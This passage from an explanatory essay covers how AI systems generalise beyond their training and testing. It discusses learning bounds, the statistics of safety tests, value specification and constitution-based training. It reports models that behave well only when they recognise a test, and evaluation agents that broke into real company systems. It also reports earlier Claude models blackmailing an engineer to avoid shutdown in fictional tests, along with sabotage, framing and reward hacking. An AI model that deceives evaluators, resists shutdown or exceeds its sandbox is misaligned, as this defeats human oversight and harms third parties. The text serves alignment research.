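*In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally* (2025) later reported the same shift across several settings, including a task about drawing balls from urns. *Pretrain-Test Task Alignment Governs Generalization in In-Context Learning* (2025) found that the shift persists when the training tasks have more structure, and that the point at which it occurs doesn't depend on the test tasks.

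In the 2023 study, the new tasks came from the same broad distribution as the training tasks, so the study didn't test the networks on an unfamiliar region. Goddard, Smith and colleagues (2025) tested that harder case in *When can in-context learning generalize out of task distribution?* Each task was a list of ten numbers, which can be pictured as a direction from the centre of a ten-dimensional sphere. They trained each network only on directions within a certain angle of one fixed direction, then tested it on the whole sphere.

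Networks trained on directions up to at least about 120° away did well everywhere on the sphere. Those trained on a smaller region did well inside it and worse outside, although some still did better than chance there. When the examples contained noise, this threshold rose to about 135°. Goddard and colleagues also trained 480 networks, varying the angle and the number of tasks. Some could do only their training tasks, some could also do new tasks from the same region, and some could do new tasks from anywhere on the sphere. Training on many tasks was not enough if the tasks were all similar.

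The successful networks did better than an ideal Bayesian learner that used the training distribution as its prior. Such a learner assigns zero probability to tasks outside the training region, so its estimate stays inside that region even when the examples clearly indicate a task outside it. The networks generalised because they had not fitted their training distribution perfectly. However, full generalisation appeared only when training left out a small part of the possible tasks, so the result is less dramatic than the angles suggest. In ten dimensions, the region within 120° of a fixed direction contains about 94% of the sphere's surface, and the region within 135° contains more than 99%.

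Kwon, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Effect of Training Task Diversity on In-Context Learning*, offer a mathematical explanation for a simplified transformer. Suppose a house's price always depends on its location, and also on its size in some training tasks and its age in others. According to their result, the trained network can handle a task in which both size and age matter, even though no training task combined them. But it will fail if the price depends on something that never mattered in training, such as the colour of the door. Mathematically, new tasks must lie within the span of the training tasks, meaning everything one can make by adding and scaling them.

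Lying within the span seems to be necessary but not sufficient. Even a small region of Goddard and colleagues' sphere spans all ten dimensions, yet full-sized transformers trained on one still failed outside it. These experiments also tested ability on artificial problems with known right answers. They give a reason to expect that variety will help with values too, but they don't show how much variety a language model would need.

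### A bound on errors in a new setting

Learning theory has a general formula for how badly a rule can do after a change of setting. Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2009), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, consider a rule h from a class of rules H, a training distribution S and a new distribution T. In its simplest form, their bound is

error_T(h) ≤ error_S(h) + ½d(S, T) + λ.

The first term, error_S(h), is how often h is wrong on the training distribution.

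The second term, ½d(S, T), measures how much the two distributions differ in how often rules in H disagree with each other. It is the largest difference, over all pairs of rules in H, between a pair's rate of disagreement under S and its rate under T.

The last term, λ, is the smallest total error that a single rule in H can have on the two distributions. It is small if some rule in H works well on both.

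To prove the bound, let h* be the rule with the smallest total error. In the new setting, h can be wrong only where h* is wrong or where h and h* disagree. Their rate of disagreement there is at most ½d(S, T) higher than in training. In training, h and h* can disagree only where at least one of them is wrong, so they disagree at a rate no higher than the sum of their training errors. Adding these limits gives the bound.

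Suppose a cow detector can use only the shape rule or the background rule. The two rules give the same answer on every training picture, but in a new region 30% of the pictures show a cow on sand or a camel on grass. Half of d is then 0.3, and λ is zero because the shape rule is always right. The bound is 0 + 0.3 + 0, or 30%, for both detectors. The actual error is 30% for a detector that uses the background and zero for one that uses shape. The bound is the same because both have the same training error and the formula has no term for the inductive bias that led training to one of them.

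For the email filter, d can be zero, because the emails haven't changed. But if 20% of them are newsletters that one firm wants to block and the other wants to read, any filter that treats both firms' emails alike has error rates at the two firms that add up to at least 20%. So λ is 0.2, and a filter that was perfect at the first firm misclassifies 20% of the emails at the second. Roughly speaking, d measures a lack of coverage and λ measures a lack of stability.

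Developers can estimate the first term before release, using held-back training data. They need inputs from the new setting to estimate d, and they also need the correct labels for those inputs to estimate λ. Without any data from the new setting, they can only assume values for d and λ.

For a large neural network, the bound is often no help even with data. Such a network can represent so many rules that some pair of them will agree on nearly all the training inputs and disagree on nearly all the new ones. Half of d is then close to 1, so the bound only guarantees that the error rate is at most about 100%. Real networks usually do much better than this worst case, and explaining why requires knowing something about their inductive bias.

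### What ten thousand successful tests show

Suppose testers run 10,000 independent trials and see no failures. If the true failure rate is p, the probability of this result is (1 − p)¹⁰⁰⁰⁰. It falls to 5% when p is about 0.03%, so the testers can say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is no higher than about 0.03%. This assumes that the trials come from the same distribution as real use.

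Now suppose that 1% of real uses are of a kind that the tests never included. The system might fail in all of them without having failed a single test. The upper limit on the overall failure rate is therefore

0.99 × 0.03% + 0.01 × 100% ≈ 1.03%.

Nearly all of this limit comes from the untested 1% of uses. Running a million tests of the old kind instead of 10,000 would lower it only to about 1.0003%. If 300 tests on the untested uses all succeeded, they would limit the failure rate there to about 1%, and the overall limit would fall to about 0.04%, with 95% confidence in each of the two parts.

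| Successful tests of the familiar kind | Successful tests of the new kind | Upper limit on the overall failure rate |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 0 | 1.03% |
| 1,000,000 | 0 | 1.0003% |
| 10,000 | 300 | 0.04% |

It is hard to know that the new kind of request exists, and the 1% figure is an estimate. Brooker observes that in security somebody is actively trying to make the environment wicked. An attacker who finds one untested kind of request that gets harmful answers can send only that kind, which makes the estimate meaningless.

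Small failure rates also add up over long tasks. Stadelmann and colleagues describe a system that inspects large items by dividing them into as many as 30 images. It judges 95% of the images correctly, but if its errors are independent, the chance of at least one mistake on an item with 30 images is 78.5%. Likewise, an agent with a failure rate of 0.03% per step has about a 26% chance of failing at least once in 1,000 steps.

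### Good marks and recognisable tests

So far, a failure has meant a wrong action that testers could recognise. Judging a system's values is harder, because feedback depends only on what the system does. Just as several reward functions could explain Anna's lunches, several sets of values could explain a model's good marks. Feedback can be quick, frequent and accurate, and so ideal for learning a skill, without giving any information about which set the model has. This matters less in chess, where people only want the program to win.

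A model can also influence its own feedback, as the doctor did. Suppose raters rely on a model's explanation to decide whether its answer is right. They will then give a high mark to a persuasive explanation of a wrong answer, which makes the model more likely to produce similar explanations. The model will appear to be doing well in the raters' records.

Trials are also weaker evidence if the model can distinguish tests from real use. Suppose it behaves well whenever an input looks like a test but might behave badly otherwise. If it recognises 9,900 of the 10,000 trials as tests, only the other 100 are evidence about real use. Even if none of them fail, the upper bound on the failure rate in use is about 3% instead of 0.03%. If the model recognises every trial, the trials provide no evidence about real use and the upper bound is 100%.

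A model can behave well in tests but not in real use without being deceptive. Anthropic's reward-hacking model behaved well only in conversation, perhaps because most of its training in good behaviour had been conversational. Developers can look for differences between tests and real use by training a classifier to tell the two kinds of input apart. If the classifier does this easily, the tested model may be able to as well.

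### From safe situations to dangerous ones

Joe Carlsmith's *Giving AIs safe motivations* (2025) describes what developers would need to trust a powerful system in situations too dangerous to test. He calls an input safe if a system receiving it has no real opportunity to escape human control, and dangerous otherwise. His plan has four parts.

First, developers get the system to follow instructions on safe inputs and check accurately that it does. They also have to make sure that it isn't a schemer, since a schemer would corrupt all the evidence from safe inputs. Then they study how its behaviour generalises from some safe inputs to others, until they understand this well enough to predict what it will do on dangerous ones. Finally, the instructions it receives in dangerous situations have to rule out taking control.

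The plan clarifies the problem by separating deception from ordinary failures of generalisation. If a system isn't deceptive, developers can study its failures much as they would any other network's. They can train it on low-stakes tasks and test it on slightly higher-stakes ones, or train it in one language and test it in another. They can also offer it fake opportunities to misbehave, which helps if the system believes they are real.

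The step from safe to dangerous inputs remains an extrapolation. Suppose developers have tried 20 different changes of situation and the system behaved well after every one. By the same calculation as for the 10,000 trials, they can be 95% confident that it would fail after no more than about 14% of such changes. Thousands of trials within each situation would not improve this figure much, because it depends on the number of changes. The figure applies to the move from safe to dangerous inputs only if that move resembles a random choice from the changes they tried. There is reason to doubt that it does, because no safe input offers a real opportunity to take control. To justify more confidence, developers would need to understand *why* the system behaved well, for example by studying its internal workings.

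Developers may also be wrong about which inputs are safe. A test provides safe evidence only if its boundaries hold, and in incidents reported in 2026 they did not. In July, OpenAI agents in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into the real systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, according to OpenAI's *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (August 2026). METR, which evaluates AI systems, published its own investigation, also in August. It found that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had joined the attack, and concluded that they seemed mainly to be trying to understand how the evaluation was scored. According to Anadolu Agency, Anthropic disclosed in July that its models had breached three real organisations during misconfigured evaluations.

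### What supports trust beyond test scores

Varied training environments provide some of the best support for trust. Developers can list what stayed constant in training, because a substitute rule could depend on any of those features, and then vary them one at a time. They can rarely try every combination, since 20 features with two settings each have more than a million. Kwon and colleagues' result gives some hope that networks can combine variations they were trained on separately, although nobody has shown this for values. Developers can also hold some requirements back from training and check whether the system meets them anyway.

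Another approach is to limit a system to conditions in which its behaviour is predictable. Zhou, Casares and colleagues, in *Predictable artificial intelligence* (2026), imagine six self-driving systems with the same average score of 62.5%. One has trouble only on winding roads and another only in fog, while the failures of others follow no simple pattern. A passenger can check the map or the weather to decide when the first two are safe to use, but cannot tell when to trust a car whose failures look random. Zhou and colleagues argue that, other things being equal, the more predictable system is better, and that a system should refuse a task when the estimated risk is too high. Setting such limits requires knowing which conditions matter, since a rule about fog and bends would not help if the real problem were low sun.

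Conditions also change after release, so someone has to keep monitoring the system. Kahneman and Klein recommend replacing human judgement with an algorithm only if, among other requirements, there is a reliable measure of success, there is a body of similar cases, and the algorithm is unlikely to become obsolete as conditions change. They consider personal loan decisions suitable, but still want people to monitor the algorithm's performance and its environment. They warn that such monitoring is hard to sustain, because people become less vigilant when a machine is in charge.

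Monitoring can miss rare failures when reviewers check only a sample of requests. Suppose a system handles a million requests and fails on 100 of them, and reviewers check a random 1%. They will see one failure on average and have about a 37% chance of seeing none. Checking at this rate is enough to detect a common fault within a few days, but it will probably miss a single disastrous action. Some errors also leave no record. A bank finds out which of its borrowers default, but not whether the people it refused would have repaid.

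Monitoring is most valuable when developers can correct the errors it finds. When a user moves a newsletter out of the spam folder, the filter's developers receive an input from the new setting together with the right answer. They lacked this data when they tried to estimate d and λ before release. They can now retrain the filter, and the user has lost only a few seconds. If a system's first serious error could be permanent, the same data would arrive too late to help, so its developers need much stronger evidence before they release it.

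## How much must be specified in advance

If a system's first serious error could be permanent, its developers have to get its values right before they release it. They could try to write down everything they want, or they could supply a few simple signals and rely on the system to learn the rest. Opinions differ widely on how much developers must write, partly because people confuse this with how much information it takes to describe human values. A full description may take a great deal of information, yet developers may have to write very little of it if the system can learn the rest from people.

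### Complex and fragile values

The best-known argument that the description is long comes from *Complexity of value*, by Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the dangers of AI. He considers a system that has to act well without learning anything more from people. He argues that its goals would have to contain a lot of information, because people value many things that do not reduce to one another. The philosopher William Frankena's list of values includes knowledge, friendship, freedom, beauty and adventure. Freedom often makes people happier, so a system whose only goal was happiness might promote freedom while its power was limited. With enough power, it could instead keep brains in permanent bliss, and would then have no reason to promote freedom.

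Yudkowsky imagines designers trying to explain "worthwhile happiness" to an AI. The AI first suggests filling the universe with tiny learning programs that receive high rewards. After correction, it suggests a human brain with a wire in its pleasure centre, and then a person living in a simulation. The designers reply that relationships should be with real people, and the AI asks what makes a relationship good. Each answer from the designers adds a fact that their earlier answers did not imply.

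Yudkowsky also expects that no simple principle will generate all these facts, partly because most strings of 1,000 bytes have no description that is much shorter. Like the uniform average in the no-free-lunch theorems, this argument treats every possibility as equally likely, but human values came from evolution, upbringing and culture, which may have given them a good deal of structure. Past failures to find such a principle are better evidence. For example, Jeremy Bentham tried to reduce all value to pleasure, and few people now think he succeeded.

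The most worrying claim is that value is fragile. If a complete description of worthwhile happiness took 1,000 bytes, a system with 950 of them might achieve none of the value instead of 95% of it. Yudkowsky's essay *Value is Fragile* gives the example of a mind that has almost all human values but lacks boredom, and so replays its single best experience for ever. LessWrong's entry *Complexity of value* compares this to dialling nine of the ten digits of a friend's phone number correctly, which does not connect you to someone 90% similar to your friend.

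Whether the telephone is the right comparison depends on how values combine. Suppose a system divides 100 units of resources among ten goods, and the benefit from each good is the square root of its share. If the overall value is the sum of the benefits, an even division is best and gives 10 × √10, or about 31.6. A system that omits one good and gives the other nine about 11.1 units each gets a total of 30, which is 95% of the best result. But if the overall value is the product of the benefits, omitting one good reduces it to zero. Adventure seems closer to the first case and consciousness to the second, since the other goods are worth little if nobody experiences them. *Value is Fragile* claims only that more than one possible omission would be ruinous, not that every omission would, but this is still a problem for developers who don't know what they have left out.

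The calculation also assumes that the system controls all the resources. If people kept a share, they could supply the missing good themselves, and they might notice that it was missing.

Yudkowsky thinks that programmers can't write out human values by hand, and that an AI will have to learn them and let people correct its mistakes. He worries that the training data may not cover any case in which the last 50 bytes make a difference.

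Language models already learn about all of Frankena's goods from human text, so developers may have little to specify even if Yudkowsky's thesis is true. This does not refute the thesis, which is about a system that learns nothing more from people.

### What a genome can specify

Human development also suggests that a short specification can be enough. Alex Turner, an alignment researcher, argues that the human genome cannot encode most human values directly, so people must learn them from simple starting signals.

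Turner compares the genome to a developer who wants an AI to value trees. The AI will probably learn a concept of trees, but nobody can know before training which parts of the network will represent it, so the developer can't write a program in advance that finds the concept and attaches a reward to it. Similarly, the genome can't specify a circuit that detects thoughts about death and responds with fear, because the concept of death forms during a person's life and probably has no predictable place in the brain. The senses do have predictable connections, so the genome could specify a circuit that detects cute faces from signals in the eye and triggers a reward. He infers that most human values come from learning and simple circuits like this one.

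People born blind provide some evidence that caring about others doesn't depend on a circuit that detects the concept of a person at a fixed place in the brain. Their brains develop a very different layout, so such a circuit would miss the concept, yet they care about others too.

Critics have replied that the genome can influence learning through more than the senses. Animals regulated hunger and reproduction long before they had large brains, and a newer learning system could take its goals from these older systems through signals inside the body. An innate detector can also pick out something complex if it acts at the right stage of learning. A newly hatched duckling follows the first large moving thing it sees, which is usually its mother, so the detector doesn't need a full description of her. If the duckling sees a person first, it follows the person, which is the kind of error one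 would expect from a proxy. Turner put the chance that the genome can detect several such mental events at about 3%, which seems too confident given these possibilities. Even so, the critics' mechanisms leave most of the detail to learning.

The neuroscientist Anthony Zador pointed out in 2019 that the human genome is too small to list all the brain's connections. It has about 3 billion letters of two bits each, which is less than a gigabyte. The brain has about 100 billion neurons, so identifying one takes about 37 bits. With 1,000 connections per neuron, a complete wiring list would need about 3.7 × 10¹⁵ bits, roughly 600,000 times what the genome can hold. The genome must therefore contain compact rules for growing a brain. Zador mainly stressed how much these rules achieve. Spiders, for example, can hunt soon after they hatch. He argued that most animal behaviour owes more to innate structure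 than to clever learning, and suggested that AI researchers look for similar structure.

However, the genome's limited capacity does not by itself rule out innate values, since Yudkowsky's hypothetical 1,000 bytes would take up about a millionth of the genome. The obstacle Turner describes is that the genome has no way to attach this information to concepts that don't exist yet.

In a 2019 essay, Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, drew a different lesson from the history of AI. Researchers working on chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision repeatedly built their own knowledge into their programs. This helped at first, but once computers were fast enough, general methods of search and learning worked better. Sutton concluded that the contents of minds are too complex to build in, and that researchers should build in only the methods that can discover them. He and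 Zador disagree less than they seem to, because evolution, which produced the structure Zador admires, is a long search.

Sutton's evidence is about ability. A chess program wins or loses regardless of what its designers believe about chess, so a general method can learn what works. For a method meant to learn values, somebody has to decide what counts as success, however fast the computers are.

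If simple circuits and an ordinary childhood are enough to give people their values, AI developers may not need to specify much in advance either. But the comparison is weak in several places. Evolution tuned the starting signals over hundreds of millions of years, and nobody knows which of them matter for kindness. Children also have bodies and grow up among people who can comfort or punish them, while a language model learns mostly from text. We also judge the results by human standards, so human development may look more reliable to us than it would to an outsider. Some people still become cruel, but others can usually restrain them because no individual is vastly more powerful than everyone else. Developers do have some advantages, since they can train a model on text that names the concepts they care about, then inspect and retrain it if the result is bad.

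### Generalising from some requirements to others

Developers can also specify many particular requirements and try to produce a system that satisfies the ones they didn't list. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua formalise this approach as Aligned-PAC learning. PAC ("probably approximately correct") learning is a standard theory of how a learner generalises from a sample of examples to new ones. In Aligned-PAC learning, the system must also generalise from a sample of requirements to new requirements.

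A proxy, in their definition, has three parts: a loss ℓ, a distribution of situations D and a threshold τ for the highest acceptable average loss. For a self-driving car, the loss might be 1 whenever the car fails to stop completely and 0 otherwise, the distribution might cover approaches to stop signs, and the threshold might be 0.001. Another proxy could measure collisions in situations with a sudden hazard. Let T be a probability distribution over all such proxies. The aim is to find a system h that minimises

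P[E[ℓ(h, x)] > τ],

where x comes from D and the proxy (ℓ, D, τ) comes from T. This is the probability that the system violates a randomly chosen requirement. The thresholds prevent one success from making up for another failure. Once the car imitates human drivers well enough on wide roads, further improvement there earns nothing, and it still has to avoid the hazards.

Proxy complexity is the number of proxies a learner must train on to do well on proxies it has not seen. We don't yet know how large this number is for modern neural networks. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua prove more about checking a finished system, which is a different task.

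The score for each violation is the square of the amount by which the average loss exceeds the threshold. If the average loss is 0.3 and the threshold is 0.1, the score is 0.2² = 0.04. If the loss is at or below the threshold, the score is zero. All losses and thresholds lie between 0 and 1. The "mis-alignment gap" is the average score over T minus the average score over the training proxies. A large gap means that the system's success in training overstates how well it meets other requirements.

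To estimate the gap, testers draw N fresh proxies from T and make N random selections from the training proxies. They test the system on k new examples for each, average the scores in each group and subtract. The first validation theorem says that the estimate is within ε of the true gap, with probability at least 1 − δ, if

N = ⌈8 ln(4/δ) / ε²⌉ and k = ⌈1/ε⌉,

where the brackets mean rounding up. For an error of 0.1 and 95% confidence, ε is 0.1 and δ is 0.05. Since ln 80 is about 4.382, N is 35.056 / 0.01, which rounds up to 3,506 fresh proxies. Each needs 10 examples, and there are two groups, so the total is 2 × 3,506 × 10 = 70,120 examples.

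The proof adds up two kinds of error. The first comes from the random draw of proxies. With these numbers, there is a 97.5% chance for each group that this error is at most 0.025. The second comes from having only ten examples per proxy. Suppose a system fails exactly half the time and the threshold is also one half, so that its true score is zero. In ten trials it will sometimes fail more than five times, so its average measured score will be 0.0125. Adding more proxies doesn't remove this bias, but the theorem limits it to 1/(4k), which is 0.025 for k = 10. If the first bound holds for both groups, each group's average is within 0.05 of the truth, and the difference between them is within 0.1.

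Because the scores are squares, a system that exceeded *every* threshold by 0.3 would have an average score of only 0.09, which is within an error of 0.1. Reducing the error to 0.01 would require about 350,000 fresh proxies and 70 million examples. Examining most proxies briefly and a few thoroughly greatly reduces the number of examples, but in the worst case the number of proxies still has to grow in proportion to 1/ε², whatever the method.

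A pass-or-fail test from the same paper gives a more useful guarantee. Suppose testers draw 600 fresh proxies, use 35 examples for each (21,000 in total), and accept the system only if it meets every threshold. A system that violated more than 1% of requirements by more than 0.1 would then have at most a 5% chance of passing. A margin of 0.1 would allow one failure in ten, which may be acceptable for politeness but is far too many for a requirement never to help someone build a bomb. Reducing the margin to 0.001 raises the number of examples per proxy in the paper's formula to about 347,000.

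These guarantees hold only if the developers stopped changing the system before the evaluation. If they use the results to improve it, they need fresh requirements to test it again. The draws also have to be independent, and each loss has to measure what it is supposed to.

Above all, the sampled requirements have to represent what the developers intend. If a company collects 100,000 requirements for a home assistant and none concerns helping one member of a household spy on another, the assistant could pass every test and still help with spying. Testing more requirements from the same collection would not reveal the problem. The proportions matter too. If one requirement in 1,000 concerns privacy, a system could violate every privacy requirement and remain well below the 1% limit. Deciding which requirements to include and how much each counts requires normative assumptions. If Yudkowsky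 is right that one omission can ruin everything, an average over requirements may also be the wrong measure.

Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua acknowledge that constructing the distribution is an open problem. They suggest that an AI agent could propose requirements and search for missing ones, but warn that the agent might miss the same things as the system it is meant to test.

Their paper also describes a training method that gives extra weight to requirements that earlier rounds left poorly satisfied, then combines the resulting models by choosing one at random each time. The method assumes that some single model could satisfy every requirement by a margin. With 1,000 requirements and a margin of 0.1 after allowing for imperfect training, about 31,700 rounds are sufficient at 95% confidence. The guarantee covers only the requirements used in training.

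### From written targets to training data

AI companies already write alignment targets, such as OpenAI's Model Spec and Anthropic's constitution for Claude, that set out part of what they want. According to *Living constitutions* (2026), Anthropic's 2023 constitution consisted of short, precise rules drawn from sources including the Universal Declaration of Human Rights and Apple's terms of service. The current one favours broad values and good judgement, and gives reasons for every value or rule it contains.

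*Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) describes an experiment in which Anthropic's researchers replaced a detailed constitution with a single principle, roughly that the AI should do what is good for humanity. The resulting model was fairly well aligned and detected harmfulness better than a model trained on human ratings, but more specific principles gave developers better control over particular behaviour. A short principle can therefore achieve a lot when a model already has some idea of what is good for humanity, but that idea then determines the details.

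A written target affects a model only after developers turn it into training data. *It's Just a Small Weapon* (2026) describes one way to do this. Developers first fine-tune a model on synthetic documents that describe the constitution's rules in various settings. They then give the constitution to another model, generate answers from it, and train their own model to give such answers without seeing the text. Finally, they use reinforcement learning, with a third model judging whether each answer follows the constitution.

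Training on documents can start even earlier. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Cameron Tice and colleagues trained four models with 6.9 billion weights, each on about 550 billion tokens. One learned from ordinary text and another from text without most discussion of AI. For the other two, the researchers added synthetic documents, about 1% of the total, in which AI systems behaved either well or badly in high-stakes situations. They then gave the models 4,174 scenarios, each with two possible actions. The misaligned action always had some practical appeal, such as avoiding shutdown. Of these scenarios, 2,671 had matching synthetic documents and 1,503 did not.

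| Pretraining text | Misaligned choices, matched scenarios | Misaligned choices, unmatched scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary text | 45% | 40% |
| Most discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Documents about misaligned AI added | 51% | 40% |
| Documents about aligned AI added | 9% | 6% |

The unmatched scenarios are the better test of generalisation, and the good documents helped just as much on them. They also helped more than removing discussion of AI did, perhaps because a model with no examples of AI in such situations has little basis for choosing. Random guessing would give 50%, so the model trained on ordinary text had only a slight preference for the aligned action. The good documents explained why the AI had rejected the other action, so the experiment doesn't separate the effect of examples from that of reasons.

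The difference survived later training as an assistant. When the models were prompted to be helpful, honest and harmless, the misalignment rate on the matched scenarios was 9% for the model trained on good documents and 34% for the ordinary one. Adding the documents only at the end of pretraining was nearly as effective, and scores on tests of ability fell by 2 to 4 percentage points. Unexpectedly, the model trained on documents about misaligned AI was also less misaligned than the ordinary model after the later training. The experiment used one training run for each condition and no reinforcement learning, and it tested choices between two written options, which is much easier than acting well over a long task.

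Documents can influence how a model interprets later examples. After training on different documents, the same cheese preferences led one model to value affordability and another to support America. Liu and colleagues describe 2026 work of this kind by Li and co-authors (a different team from Li, Dai and colleagues), who trained models on synthetic documents about following a specification so that examples of one principle would help the models follow the rest. This can work only if developers can anticipate which explanations the model might otherwise adopt. Liu and colleagues had only modest success in predicting how values affect each other, which suggests that anticipating these explanations is difficult.

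### Teaching the reasons

The most direct evidence on reasons comes from *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026). In fictional tests, earlier Claude models had sometimes blackmailed an engineer to avoid being shut down. The researchers, most of them at Anthropic, tried several ways to prevent this in Claude Sonnet 4. They measured the average rate of misbehaviour across three kinds of scenario, involving blackmail, sabotaging research and framing someone for a crime.

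They began with about 10,000 transcripts in which an assistant faced a similar temptation and resisted it. Training on these lowered the rate only from 22% to 15%. They then generated new transcripts with extra instructions that led the assistant to discuss its ethical reasons, and removed the instructions before training. The new transcripts lowered the rate to about 3%, although the assistant resisted the temptation in both sets. With about three times as much of the new data, the rate fell to about 1%.

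In another dataset, the user rather than the assistant faced an ethical dilemma, and the assistant gave thoughtful advice. Training on 3 million tokens of this advice achieved the same improvement as 85 million tokens of temptation scenarios. This result is also stronger evidence of generalisation, because the model learned by advising other people and the tests required it to act for itself.

Training on scenarios close to the test can make the test misleading. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was trained on such scenarios and almost never blackmailed anyone afterwards. But in situations far from its training, it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which had not been trained on scenarios close to the test.

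These results favour reasons over bare examples, but the comparison does not isolate the effect of reasons. The instructions that produced the ethical discussion also told the assistant to be honest and to follow established rules. Claude also rewrote every answer in the advice dataset to fit the constitution more closely, and without this step the rate was 19%. The quality of the answers may therefore matter as much as the presence of reasons.

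Kutasov and colleagues also trained models on documents about the constitution and fictional stories about admirable AI systems, none of them aimed at the test scenarios. Training on a large, carefully prepared set reduced the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%. The documents taught the constitution's contents better than conversations with the same information did, and the benefit persisted through later reinforcement learning. But the models still answered differently when asked what Claude believes than when asked what they themselves believe, so they had apparently learned what the constitution says about Claude without fully adopting it.

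Most of these experiments used Anthropic's small and medium-sized models, and the company designed both the training and the tests. The researchers do not claim that their methods would stop a model from learning to hack rewards in an environment that encourages it. If the reward conflicts with the arguments for honesty that a model was trained on, the model can still get more reward by cheating, however good those arguments are.

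### How rules, reasons and examples extend to new cases

Suppose an AI agent manages a company's files and needs to free some space. Its developers want it to protect customers' data, but they haven't foreseen that it could overwrite a customer's file with a blank one.

| What the developers supply | How it should extend to the new case | How it could fail |
|---|---|---|
| The rule "never delete a customer's file without permission" | The agent applies the wording | Overwriting is not literally deleting |
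| The reason that customers rely on their data and may be unable to replace it | The agent works out what would protect the data | The agent decides that the customer no longer needs this file |
| Examples in which an assistant asks before deleting a file | The agent treats similar situations alike | The agent learns to ask only before using the "delete" command |

Rules are easier to check than reasons or examples, since a simple program can block a command or record that the agent used it. They suit cases where a single failure would be disastrous and the forbidden action is easy to recognise. Reasons can cover actions that nobody listed, but they give the agent more discretion, and a user who wants it to misbehave can give it a persuasive reason to make an exception. Examples show in detail what to do, but the agent's inductive bias determines which features of them it treats as important.

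How a model generalises from a reason also depends on inductive bias, because the reason is itself text that the model must interpret. Earlier training determines what the model takes "rely on their data" to cover. A model can also learn to give the reason without acting on it, so developers need examples in which it does both. Kutasov and colleagues had the most success when they combined explanations of principles with demonstrations of good behaviour.

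A fairer comparison would train three copies of one model on equal amounts of text, giving one copy rules, another reasons and the third examples. It would then test them on cases like the overwritten file, where a rule's wording and purpose lead to different actions. Some cases should also reward the agent for choosing the wrong action.
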